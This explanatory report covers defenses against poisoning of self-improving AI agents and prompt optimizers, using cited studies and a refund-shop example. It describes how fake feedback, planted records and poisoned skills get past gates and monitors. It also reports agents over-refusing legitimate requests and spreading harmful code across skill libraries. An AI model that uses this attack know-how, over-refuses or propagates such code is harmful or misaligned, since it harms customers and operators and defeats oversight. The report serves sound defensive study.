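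An agent can refuse legitimate requests even when its rules are narrow enough. Across the ten Nemotron repetitions with the check, 15 proposed rules were already narrow enough, the optimizer successfully narrowed nine others, and one remained too broad. The agent refused legitimate requests in five repetitions, but the broad rule can explain the refusals in only one. In at least four, every rule had passed the check. Noor and Jiang also saw agents refuse when the rule contained the correct exception, apparently because the request looked so much like the attack. An operator therefore has to test the agent's behavior as well as the text of the rule.

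### Membrane: examples of what to allow

*Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) presents a defense in which a separate guard model decides whether a request may reach the assistant. The guard consults a memory in which each entry states when to block a certain kind of request and which similar requests to allow. The system writes each entry by learning from a harmful request matched with a harmless counterpart.

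Without this pairing, the rate of false refusals rose from 3.5% to 15.3% on HarmBench and from 6.3% to 26.2% on AgentHarm. Attacks also succeeded slightly more often, despite the additional refusals.

Pairing doesn't fully remove the pressure toward caution. When Membrane kept learning from a live stream of one new type of attack, false refusals increased in 11 of 12 tests. In the most extreme case, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 35% while false refusals rose from 5% to 17%.

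Choi and colleagues also poisoned Membrane's memory in two experiments on HarmBench. In one, the attacker presented harmful requests as safe to get them past the guard. In the other, the attacker presented safe requests as harmful so that the guard would refuse them. The table shows the results with 20% of the data poisoned.

| Attacker's aim and measure | Before the attack | Attacker influences the feedback | Attacker writes directly into the memory | Direct writing, with little weight on unvetted entries |
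|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let harmful requests through: ASR | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Let harmful requests through: false refusals | 5.0% | 9.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Block safe requests: false refusals | 10.8% | 15.4% | 32.1% | 10.8% |

The attacker controlled the feedback in both experiments, but with opposite aims. In the first, the attacker wanted the guard to be more permissive and raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 2.1% to 2.5%, but false refusals rose by more. In the second, the attacker wanted the guard to be more restrictive and raised false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%.

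The changes are small. All the percentages in the table fit a test with 240 requests. If the test had that many, the rise in the ASR is a single request. The rise in false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4% would be 11 requests, which could also be chance, and there was no rise with 10% poisoned data. The increase to 32.1% is much too large to be chance, but it required an attacker with direct access to the memory.

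The guard was hard to mislead partly because it rarely received the poisoned entries. When the attacker worked through feedback, the search retrieved them at most 7.5% of the time, and a second model discarded over a third of those retrieved. The guard also uses entries as background information for its own decision, while SED puts its rules into the agent's system prompt.

These figures don't show that Membrane resists poisoning better than SED. Membrane's false refusal rate is averaged over many kinds of harmless requests, while the drop from 50 to 18 completed tasks covers only the kind the attacker chose. A rule that blocks one kind of request completely could barely change Membrane's average.

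Giving little weight to unvetted entries restored Membrane's normal behavior, even after entries had been written to it directly. SED couldn't easily use the same safeguard, because its useful rules also come from runs that an attacker influenced.

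## Deciding which evidence may change the instructions

Membrane limited the damage from poisoned entries by giving little weight to unvetted ones. The operator of a prompt optimizer can make similar choices before a new prompt or skill takes effect. Researchers have tested only some of these choices, mostly in small tests.

| Measure | What researchers have tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take feedback only from trusted people or programs | Attacks through both channels, but not the restriction itself | Fewer problems come to light |
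| Mark off user text from scores | One optimizer with one metric | A few extra tokens |
| Reduce comments to fixed fields | A related test that removed an attacker's notes | Useful details disappear |
| Limit each contributor's influence | Membrane's weighting, and mathematical results for reward learning | Frequent users count for less |
| Require independent support | A pilot with 25 poisoned candidates and one control | Rare problems take longer to fix |
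| Compare several unrelated metrics | Apparently nothing | Staff have to investigate disagreements |
| Test on trusted, private cases | Accuracy tests, and a check for overly broad rules | Someone has to write the cases |
| Have a person read the change | Apparently nothing | Staff time and slower updates |

### Taking feedback only from trusted sources

An operator can accept requests from outsiders but take scores and critiques only from its own staff, known experts, or software that checks answers against the operator's records. Zhao and colleagues conclude from their October 2025 experiments that feedback is a much more dangerous channel than requests.

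Outsiders who can't give feedback can still influence the instructions through their queries. In the TBA experiments, the attacker only submitted tasks, and the optimizer still wrote hidden rules into skills. If a judge model replaces customers' ratings, customers can still influence the feedback because the judge reads what they write.

The operator also loses information, since customers' complaints often identify problems that a model misses. A compromise is to treat each complaint as a tip, which an employee checks before writing the feedback. If the online shop gets 250 thumbs-down in a month and each takes three minutes to check, the employee spends 12.5 hours on them. The employee could see that the two people who demanded refunds had no orders, and record both refusals as correct.

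### Giving the optimizer less text

Tags around each query removed most of the effect of fake scores, but the optimizer still read the customers' words. In a stricter design, a separate model would read each comment and fill in a form with fixed options. Software would then pass only the form to the optimizer, so a customer could no longer suggest the wording of the next prompt. With 20 topics and eight kinds of complaint, there are 160 possible forms, so each carries at most log₂ 160 ≈ 7.3 bits. That is about as much as a score from 0 to 100, and far less than a written comment.

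This design is a proposal, but one SkillPoison result supports it. In one setting, the attack did little damage once the researchers removed the attacker's explanatory notes.

The form would also discard useful details, such as a customer's remark that the warranty page gives the wrong period. It limits what an attacker can say but not how often they can say it. Fifty false complaints would become fifty forms marked "refunds, too many checks", which might look more like a common problem than fifty differently worded comments.

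### One attacker with many accounts

Suppose the shop asks customers to rate, from 0 to 10, every conversation in which the assistant asked for an order number. The optimizer may revise the refund check only if the combined rating falls below 5. One hundred honest customers, all of whom have bought something, give one rating each. Sixty give an 8 and forty give a 6, so their average is 7.2. An attacker opens 40 accounts and leaves five ratings of 0 from each. Three of these accounts have made a purchase.

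| How the shop combines the ratings | Result under this attack | What the attacker needs for a result below 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ratings | 2.4 | 9 accounts with five ratings each |
| Average, one rating per account | 5.1 | 45 accounts |
| Average, one rating per verified customer | 7.0 | 45 accounts with a purchase |
| Median, one rating per account | 6 | 100 accounts |

The per-account cap barely protects the refund check, because an attacker would need just five more accounts to get around it. If accounts are free, the cap only delays the attacker.

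Counting only verified customers makes the attack more expensive, but perhaps not enough to deter it. If the cheapest item costs $3, the 42 missing purchases cost $126, and one false refund might be worth more. The shop would also ignore people who ask about refunds before their first purchase.

The median protects the rule until the attacker has as many accounts as there are honest raters. Without the cap per account, the median would fail because 200 of the 300 ratings are zeros. The median can also hide a real problem. Suppose the forty customers who gave a 6 had received their items as gifts, had no order number, and gave a 0 instead. The average would fall to 4.8 and the shop would look into it, but the median would stay at 8.

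All of these methods combine numbers, so they can't combine written comments. If the optimizer reads the conversations, the attacker's three verified accounts might be enough, since three planted records in 100 were usually enough in the SkillClaw trials.

An operator could accept only one record per person in each batch. A single planted record usually failed in the SkillClaw trials, but an attacker can try again after every update. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The operator therefore has to cap each person's contributions across updates.

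### What mathematical guarantees cover

Research on reward models offers some guarantees for learning from false feedback, under strict assumptions. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) treat false preferences as rare outliers. Their method gives each comparison a correction term, which can attribute a surprising choice to rater error instead of changing the estimated reward. A penalty keeps most of these corrections at zero. They prove that, as the data grow, the method learns the true reward and identifies the outliers.

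Besides some technical conditions, the proof requires the number of false labels to grow more slowly than the number of comparisons. For example, false labels could rise from 100 in 10,000 comparisons to 1,000 in a million, which lowers their share from 1% to 0.1%. An attacker who keeps 1% of the labels false as the product grows would break this assumption. Bukharin and colleagues mainly had honest errors in mind, such as those caused by personal bias or too little training.

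Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, allow for deliberate attacks. Their system makes decisions over K episodes and receives one comparison in each, and an attacker may reverse up to C of these comparisons. The *regret* is the total amount by which the system falls short of the best possible strategy. Leaving out logarithmic factors and smaller terms, they prove that it grows no faster than

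(d/κ) · √(K/α) + dC/(κα)

Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ describes how preferences depend on differences in reward. The system concentrates on the worst share α of outcomes, for instance the worst 10%. Dividing by K gives the regret per episode:

(d/κ) / √(αK) + (d/(κα)) · (C/K)

The left-hand term shrinks as the system collects more data. The right-hand term depends on C/K, the share of comparisons that the attacker reverses, so collecting more data doesn't shrink it if that share stays the same. More caution about bad outcomes, which means a smaller α, also weakens the guarantee. The right-hand term is ten times as large with α = 0.1 as with α = 1.

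The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the effects of the system's actions are known, and that the attacker can only reverse labels. A prompt optimizer doesn't meet these conditions, because it reads text and can write a rule that nobody had considered. An operator might use a method like Bukharin and colleagues' to train a reward model as the metric, but any guarantee would cover only the metric, not what the optimizer does with the scores.

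### The provenance gate

*Provenance* is a record of who supplied a piece of data and what was derived from it. Chen and colleagues used it in a pilot defense against their own PoisonedEvolution attack. The defense lets a pattern change a skill only if at least three users and three clusters of records support it. A cluster is a group of records that seem to share an origin, such as linked accounts or a common template. The defense also rejects a pattern if one source dominates its support, and it penalizes records with very similar texts.

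The researchers tested the gate on one behavior, sending data to an outside address. They planted three records in each batch of 30. Without the gate, the optimizer wrote the behavior into the skill in all 25 trials. The gate blocked all 25 poisoned candidates and accepted the one legitimate control, a pattern supported by five varied sessions.

The gate was bound to reject the planted records, because they formed a single cluster in each trial and the gate requires three clusters. The trials therefore confirm that the gate applies its rule, but not that it can detect an attacker. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the software had already grouped the records correctly. In a real product, someone would have to infer which accounts belong together from payment details, devices or writing style.

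The single control also provides little evidence about how often the gate accepts honest lessons, because a gate that wrongly rejected half of them would still accept one control half the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated fake accounts could imitate diversity. Three accounts that looked unrelated and described the same behavior in different words might meet every condition.

The requirement can also block corrections that honest users need. Suppose a skill has eight users, as many as in the SkillClaw simulation, and each has a 20% chance of running into a certain fault in a given week. The chance that at least three users run into it that week is about 20%, so in most weeks the gate would reject the correction.

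Once a poisoned rule is in a skill, honest users' agents may follow it, and their records will then seem to confirm it independently. Chen and colleagues didn't measure this effect, but they suggest tracking skill versions and testing how agents perform without the rule. A gate could also ignore records from agents that already had the rule.

For each rule, they recommend keeping the records that support and contradict it, the groups of contributors, the optimizer's version and the exact change in the text. A conventional check of a file's origin wouldn't catch the poisoned skill, because the operator's own optimizer wrote it.

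### Splitting the records into separate batches

*Development-time threats*, security guidance from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes a similar use of agreement to limit the effect of poisoned training data. The operator randomly divides the training data, trains a model on each part and ignores any model whose output deviates from the others. OWASP notes that this works less well as the share of poisoned data rises.

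An operator could adapt the idea to skills by dividing 90 records into three equal batches, running the optimizer on each, and keeping only the rules that appear in at least two results. In PoisonedEvolution, the attack succeeded 20% of the time with one planted record in 30 and 84% of the time with two. Based on those rates, if three planted records are distributed at random and the batches are independent, a bad rule would appear in at least two results roughly 14% of the time. When the optimizer read three planted records in a single batch of 100, the attack succeeded 88% of the time.

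Six planted records, two in each batch, would raise the estimate to 93%, so the attacker could overcome the defense by doubling the effort. Putting all of one person's records into the same batch would stop anyone with a single account from influencing two results. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement on skills. It would require three times as much optimization and discard legitimate lessons that appear in only one batch.

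### Several unrelated metrics

Zhao and colleagues proposed comparing independent metrics to flag cases where the results differ widely. Nobody appears to have measured how well this works.

Metrics with different names can still depend on the same source. The helpfulness and correctness ratings in their experiments came from one reward model, so someone who took over that model would have controlled both. The shop could instead compare a judge model's estimate of customer satisfaction with the number of test refunds approved without a matching order. Rewrite B would score well on satisfaction but badly on refunds.

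Honest metrics disagree too, and investigating every difference takes time. Suppose the shop rescales two metrics so that each has a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is ρ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

√(2(1 − ρ))

If the differences are normally distributed and staff check every one larger than 2, they will check about 455 of 10,000 honest conversations when ρ is 0.5, but only about 16 when ρ is 0.8. Choosing metrics that nearly always agree saves work, but such metrics are also more likely to make the same mistakes.

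How the gate combines the metrics also matters. If it averages them, a very high score on a hijacked metric can make up for a poor score elsewhere. If it rejects any new prompt that does worse on any metric, someone who controls one metric can block good changes but can't get a bad one accepted through that metric alone. Neither method would catch an unwanted action that no metric measures, such as the extra outputs in the BadEvolve experiments.

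### Trusted test cases that stay private

An update gate is more reliable if outsiders cannot influence its test. The operator can write test cases with known correct answers and keep them separate from customer traffic. They need to include both requests that the assistant should refuse and legitimate requests that resemble them. For the shop, these would include refund claims with and without a real order. Rewrite B would fail the cases without a real order, and a prompt that refused every refund would fail the cases with one.

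The variety of cases matters more than their number. If a bad rule spoils a share s of one kind of request, a test with k independent cases of that kind misses the damage with probability

(1 − s)ᵏ

After the attack on SED, each legitimate membership task had a 0.64 chance of exposing the problem (s = 0.64). A test with five such tasks would have missed it only about 0.6% of the time (0.36⁵), but even a thousand tasks on other subjects would not have exposed it.

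The operator also has to allow for chance. Suppose the old and new prompts both give a harmful answer to 7% of requests on average. In a test with 100 requests, the new prompt will still look worse somewhat less than half the time. A gate that rejected every apparent loss would block many good updates. But if the gate allows a loss of two percentage points each night, ten updates could lower safety by 20 points. Comparing every candidate with a fixed, approved prompt instead of yesterday's version prevents this gradual decline.

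The test cases should stay hidden from the optimizer as well as from outsiders. SkillOpt's optimizer, for example, reads rejected edits, which could gradually reveal what the test contains. An operator can reduce this risk by using a second test only to decide whether to release the finished prompt. New attacks may still get through, as they did against GEPA's instruction for protecting an assistant's memory, which had a perfect validation score.

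When a prompt contains several changes, the operator should judge each change as well as the whole prompt. The operator can test the prompt repeatedly, leaving out one change each time, and keep only the changes that improve the results on trusted cases. For Rewrite B, this would keep the short delivery replies and the warranty terms and remove the new refund rule. This method needs one extra test run for each change and might lose changes that work only in combination.

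No study appears to have tested a gate that combines trusted safety cases with similar legitimate requests. SkillOpt's gate measured accuracy and gave no visible protection against BadEvolve. The closest measured example is the check for overly broad rules, which recovered part of the lost usefulness. OWASP warns that tests can miss backdoors because they usually consist of normal cases.

### Having a person read the change

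A reviewer can find a hidden condition by reading the new prompt, which takes only minutes if the prompt is as short as SkillOpt's finished skills. But no study appears to have measured how often reviewers recognize a poisoned rule.

Chen and colleagues suggest showing the reviewer where each change came from and what evidence contradicts it. For Rewrite B, the shop's reviewer would see that the new refund rule is based on two conversations with people who had no order. This would make the rule much easier to judge than if the reviewer saw only its wording.

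OWASP's guide to threats against AI agents warns that attackers can send reviewers so many requests that the reviewers approve changes in a hurry. An outsider might do this to an optimizer's reviewers by sending many complaints, which could lead the optimizer to propose many edits. The operator could limit the number of proposals per week, or require the closest review for changes that remove a restriction or affect payments. The reviewer also needs the authority to stop a release. OpenAI released its sycophantic update even though some expert testers had doubts about it.

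### What official guidance recommends

OWASP's guide covers several of these measures in its advice on agent memory. It recommends recording the source of every memory update, storing only information from trusted sources, and having other agents or an outside check validate a change before it persists across sessions. It also recommends version control and peer review for prompts and memory definitions, as for program code. In one scenario that closely resembles the shop example, an attacker puts false refund policies into a shared memory, and other customer-service agents then follow them.

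*Development-time threats* extends this protection to feedback. It treats system prompts, feedback datasets and reward functions as material that shapes an agent's behavior. OWASP advises operators to restrict who can change this material, have different people write, review and deploy changes, and test changes against attacks before release. For data poisoning, it also refers to entries in ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems that the research organization MITRE maintains.

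OWASP also recommends checking that the material in use matches the approved version. This would catch an unauthorized edit to a prompt file, but not a poisoned update that had passed the gate, because that update would then be the approved version.

OWASP (2025) gives memory poisoning its own entry, ASI06, in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, launched in December 2025. OWASP's separate list for language-model applications, updated in August 2026, includes data and model poisoning, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. These lists help operators set priorities, but they aren't evidence that a particular defense works.

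OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Once a user approved the installation of a malicious software package, the package could write to the agent's persistent memory. The planted text then reached the system prompt in later sessions and other projects. Anthropic closed that path by removing user memories from the system prompt. The user had approved an ordinary installation, not a change to the agent's instructions, so a useful approval step has to show what will change.

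OWASP also supports an open-source tool that uses a series of detectors and a policy file to screen everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory, as Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports. Such screening can stop text that looks like an attack, but poisoned evidence may look ordinary, and a filter for malicious prompts barely affected the OEP attack.

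## Rollback, removal and limits on what the instructions can do

Some bad updates will pass every check, so an operator also needs a way to undo them. Restoring the previous prompt takes a minute, but by then the bad rule may have spread to skills, stored records and documents that the agent wrote. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes these leftovers as persistent descendants, meaning material that stays in use after someone corrects or deletes the source it came from.

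### SkillJack: the skill remains after the record is gone

In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can get poisoned records into the material an agent learns from but has no direct access to its skill library. They wrote 65 records in which a harmful action, such as sending data to an outside address, looked like a routine part of the job. Two systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, turned the records into skills. DeepSeek-v4-flash was the only model used, including for judging.

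Ying and colleagues tested deletion on SkillX with 25 tasks. The attack succeeded in 17 tasks when the agent had the poisoned record itself, in 10 when it had only the skills, and in 8 after the researchers deleted the records. They conclude that 80% of the attacks survive deletion.

The deletion didn't change the skill library, so there is no obvious reason for any of the attacks to have stopped working. The drop of two successes may reflect variation in which skill the model chose. The test mainly confirms that nothing in the system removes a skill when its source disappears. It counted an attack as successful if a judge model or a pattern search flagged the chosen skill as harmful, so it doesn't show how often an agent would have done damage.

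The poisoned material also became harder to recognize. The judge flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the skills SkillX made from them. Part of this drop may have occurred because the 65 records produced 264 skills. If only one skill per record contained the harmful action, a perfect judge would flag about 25% of them. But friendly names and descriptions also helped the attack. In samples of 30 skills, the judge flagged 37% when it saw only the content and 10% when it also saw the name and description. A reviewer might therefore catch more poisoned skills by reading the content first.

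Ying and colleagues tested two defenses on 15 SkillX tasks. One attack succeeded when a model reviewed new skills, and none succeeded when a monitor blocked risky actions. With both defenses in place, two attacks succeeded. The researchers suspect the defenses interfered with each other, but the difference could easily be chance. The monitor searched for 16 patterns written for SkillX. On Anything2Skill, which words the same actions differently, 85% of attacks still succeeded. The rate fell to 20% after the researchers examined the failures and extended the list to 54 patterns.

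### EVOMAL: copies that outlive the original

In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that carry harmful code from stored skills into new ones, whereas in SkillJack the harmful skill stays where it is. For each task, the agent looks up the five stored skills with the most similar descriptions, uses them as examples to write a new skill, and stores it. The attacker only publishes a few skills, in which the harmful code looks like a standard part of every tool.

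The researchers added eight such skills to a library of 232 harmless ones and ran 153 programming tasks with each of six models. The agent copied the harmful pattern into a new skill in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, depending on the model. The setup favored the attack somewhat, because the agent had to write a tool for every task and the researchers chose tasks that suited such tools. Across all 500 tasks in the collection, the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 25.8% instead of 41.8%.

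Wu and colleagues then removed the planted skills and continued for five rounds, replacing half the library with the agent's own new skills each round. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the share of tasks that produced a harmful skill rose to 68%. It rose slightly with Gemma 4, to 29%, held steady with Devstral, and declined slowly with GPT-OSS. It dropped immediately to the normal level with MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although DeepSeek had copied the pattern most often at the start.

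They explain the difference with a formula from the study of epidemics. The average number of new harmful skills that one harmful skill produces per round is

ρ = c × q × φ

where c is the chance that the agent copies the pattern when it sees the skill, q is the number of times per round that a search finds the skill, and φ is the share of new skills that remain in the library. The pattern can keep spreading if ρ is above 1 and eventually dies out if it is below. For example, with c = 0.6, φ = 0.5 and q = 4, ρ is 1.2. If the skill is so specialized that only one search per round finds it, ρ is 0.3. DeepSeek's new skills were specialized in this way, while Qwen's were general enough to turn up in unrelated tasks. The formula is only a rough guide, since the researchers' own estimate for DeepSeek wrongly predicted that the pattern would spread.

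These agents copied program code from a library, which an optimizer that maintains a single system prompt doesn't have. The result is more relevant to optimizers that read existing skills while writing new ones, though the experiments didn't cover written rules.

Deleting files by name would not have cleaned the library. A blocklist of all the planted skills' names matched none of the 275 copies, because the agents had given the copies new names. Another filter rejected harmful skills before they entered the library, but by then the agent had already run the harmful code in 49 of 153 tasks.

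Wu and colleagues also propose quarantining new skills in a separate area, where agents can't load them until a curator signs them. They prove that this stops the copies from spreading, as long as nobody can forge a signature or get a harmful skill signed. The quarantine doesn't stop the first infection, and someone has to review every new skill.

### How a bad rule gathers support

A bad instruction also changes the evidence the optimizer sees afterwards. Suppose the online shop adopts Rewrite B, which drops the refund check. Over the next four days, 40 honest customers ask for refunds, get them without questions and give a thumbs-up. The optimizer now has 42 records that seem to support the rule, 40 of them from unrelated people. A gate that requires support from three independent users would accept the rule.

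The 40 customers had orders and would have received their refunds under the old prompt too, so their praise isn't evidence against the check. But the assistant no longer asks anyone for an order number, so new conversations can't show that most customers don't mind the question. Without the records from versions that contained the rule, the only evidence of how customers react to the question is the two original complaints, both from the same person.

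Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, found a similar problem in agents' memories that arises without an attacker. An agent that acts on an outdated policy may write its conclusion back into memory. That note then preserves the error, so consulting the same memory again isn't an independent check.

### Versions and links

To undo an update, the shop needs to know what went into it. For each version of the prompt, it can store the text, the previous version, the records that the optimizer read, the models involved and the test results. It should also label each new conversation with the number of the version that produced it. These links can't form a circle, because a conversation can only come from a version that already existed.

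Chen and colleagues recommend linking each rule to the records behind it, which is harder. The optimizer can name those records when it proposes the rule, but a model's explanation of its own edit may be wrong or incomplete. Linking each rule to the whole batch is safer, but it also puts harmless rules under suspicion. The shop can use the links to named records to review a rule and the links to whole batches to search for damage. To check a suspect rule, it can rerun the optimizer without the suspect records and see whether the rule comes back.

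*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that most work on provenance produces static logs, which are too limited to trace and remove derived material. Very little of it preserves links to the original records when software condenses several into one, as a prompt optimizer does with every batch.

### Tracing and removing one bad rule

Suppose the shop's original prompt is version 10, and Rewrite B becomes version 11 on Monday night. On Tuesday night the optimizer writes version 12, which adds two rules. On Friday an accountant notices refunds without matching orders. The shop stops the optimizer, temporarily restores version 10 and follows the links in both directions.

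| What the shop finds | Where it came from | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Two complaints about the refund check | One person with two accounts | Excludes them from every future batch and keeps a locked copy |
| Version 11: no refund check | The two complaints | Removes the rule |
| Version 11: short delivery replies, warranty terms | Two other customers | Keeps both rules after a new test |
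| Version 12: offer a refund for every late parcel | Praise for quick refunds under version 11 | Removes the rule |
| Version 12: mention holiday opening hours | An unrelated question | Keeps the rule after a new test |
| A help page saying that refunds need no proof | The assistant, under version 11 | Corrects the page |
| 40 thumbs-up for refunds | Conversations under versions 11 and 12 | Stops using them as evidence about refunds |
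| Refunds without an order | The missing check | Asks staff to recover the money where possible |

Version 13 is version 10 plus the three rules that passed the new test. Before releasing it, the shop tries it on refund claims with and without a real order. The shop also reruns the optimizer on Monday's batch without the two complaints, to check that the refund rule doesn't return.

Each simpler remedy would have left part of the problem unsolved. Returning to version 10 for good would have lost three useful rules and left the complaints in the data. Deleting only the complaints would have left the refund rule in the prompt, as in SkillJack. Neither would have corrected the help page, which the assistant might read again.

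Marking a record as invalid also isn't enough unless the software checks the mark. Shen and colleagues tested five memory systems that are supposed to replace outdated facts. Two still returned a revoked policy and ranked it above its replacement, though one did so only after the researchers had changed a default setting. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts lowered this only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text identified which policy was outdated. When the software filtered out revoked records before the model saw them, no agent took the unsafe action.

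A week without incidents after the cleanup is weak evidence that it worked. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that an unsafe update can have no visible effect until a later task activates it. The shop therefore has to test directly for the removed behavior, including with any known trigger.

### Releasing a new version to a few customers first

Software companies often give an update to a small share of users and compare the results with those of the old version. None of the poisoning experiments tested this method for optimized prompts, but it exposes fewer people to a bad rule. It also lets the optimizer compare conversations with and without the rule, because the old version stays in use.

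The shop has to assign customers at random and compare refunds made without a matching order, because Rewrite B would win again on thumbs-up. It would lose on refunds as soon as the first customer demanded one without an order, but that may take a while. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a month, sends a tenth of them to the new version, and gets such a demand in one conversation out of 200. After one day, the new version would have handled about 33 conversations, and the chance that at least one included such a demand is only 15% (1 − 0.995³³). After a month, the chance is over 99%.

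A staged release therefore doesn't fit well with an optimizer that rewrites the prompt every night. The shop could combine several weeks of proposals into one release, or test rare but expensive cases itself instead of waiting for customers to bring them.

### A part of the prompt that the optimizer can't edit

The shop could also divide its prompt in two. Staff would write a fixed part with the refund check and other important rules, and the optimizer would edit only the rest. Software would join the two parts before each conversation, so the optimizer could not remove the check, whatever scores it received.

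Fixed instructions can work very well. Wu and colleagues added a short note to the system prompt telling agents not to copy the kind of boilerplate their attack relied on. The share of tasks that produced a harmful skill fell to 2.6% or less in every test but one, where it was 6.7% (one task in 15), and the agents didn't complete significantly fewer tasks. The note also held up against several rewritten attacks. But the operator has to know what to forbid, because a general warning was much less effective. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it left the rate at about 30%, compared with 41.8% without any warning.

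A fixed rule is only text, and the target model may not follow it. In five of the scenarios that Shen and colleagues tested, the prompt explicitly prohibited the unsafe action, but agents still took it in 12.9% of trials after reading the outdated policy. Most of these failures came from one scenario about deleting backups, and without it the rate was 4.6%. The optimizer could cause a similar conflict by adding a line about quick refunds to the editable part. The update gate should therefore check whether new rules contradict the fixed ones.

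### Checking every update like a new submission

A skill written by someone else may be safe when an operator installs it but change later. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) tested a defense that treats each update as a new submission. The defense checks who published the update and which outside software the update uses, then measures how much the instructions have changed from the previous version. It caught 92.5% of malicious updates, whereas every one got through when updates weren't rechecked.

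The 100% figure isn't really a measurement, since a system that accepts every update accepts every malicious one. The 92.5% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state how many updates were tested. The 327 harmless skills came from a public marketplace, but the researchers generated the attacks themselves. The paper also describes these attacks inconsistently, listing returns to old versions and abandoned skills in the setup, but unauthorized permissions, inserted instructions, replaced tools, compromised dependencies and false publishers in the results. The test therefore shows that renewed checks can help, but gives little idea of how many real attacks they would catch.

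The defense also flagged 37% of harmless updates. If 10 out of 1,000 updates were malicious, it would catch about nine of them and raise 366 false alarms. Someone would have to read about 40 flagged updates to find each malicious one.

A prompt optimizer would probably fare worse with this method, because a legitimate rewrite of the whole prompt could look like a larger change than a single sentence that drops the refund check. Badhe and Tiwari report that the malicious updates that got through were subtle inserted instructions, which resemble a poisoned rule more closely than a false publisher does.

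### Limits outside the prompt

Even if a prompt instructs the shop's assistant to pay a refund, the payment software can still reject it if there is no matching order. This check works regardless of the instructions because the payment software doesn't process them. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) argues for enforcing such policies in the data systems that agents use instead of in each agent.

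The simplest limits are permissions. If the assistant lacks permission to delete customer records, no skill can make it delete them. Data-flow rules are more flexible, because they depend on where information came from and where it is going. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, has one model plan the work from the user's request alone, while another reads untrusted text without access to tools. Ordinary software tracks the origin of each value and checks it against a policy before a tool runs. The policy might let an agent email a report to a colleague but not to an address it found on a web page.

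Small tests suggest that such rules are more dependable than a request in the prompt. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), outside policies stopped a data leak in all five trials of each setup, while an agent with only a warning in its prompt sent the secret plans to the attacker every time. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each tool call before it runs and its result afterwards. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and the agents' usefulness in those tests ranged from 64.2% to 91%. Kravchenko and colleagues designed the system partly because earlier data-flow controls blocked too much harmless work.

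*SPA* (2026) notes that when each tool has detailed rules, the guarantees depend on people having written those rules correctly and completely. Even with a runtime monitor, 23% of attacks succeeded in another of Badhe and Tiwari's experiments, because their software lost track of sensitive data when the model paraphrased it.

Poisoned optimization poses a further problem for data-flow systems because they usually trust the operator's instructions, and the optimizer writes its rules into those instructions. A policy that checks only whether an instruction came from the operator would accept a poisoned rule, but one that forbids sending customer data outside the company, whoever gives the instruction, would still block the transfer.

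Permission and data-flow rules can't separate correct answers from wrong ones. If a poisoned prompt makes the assistant give the wrong warranty period, recommend one brand over a better one or send every warranty question to the staff, the assistant uses the same tools and data as it would for a good answer. The payment software can't stop any of this, so the shop has to test the answers.
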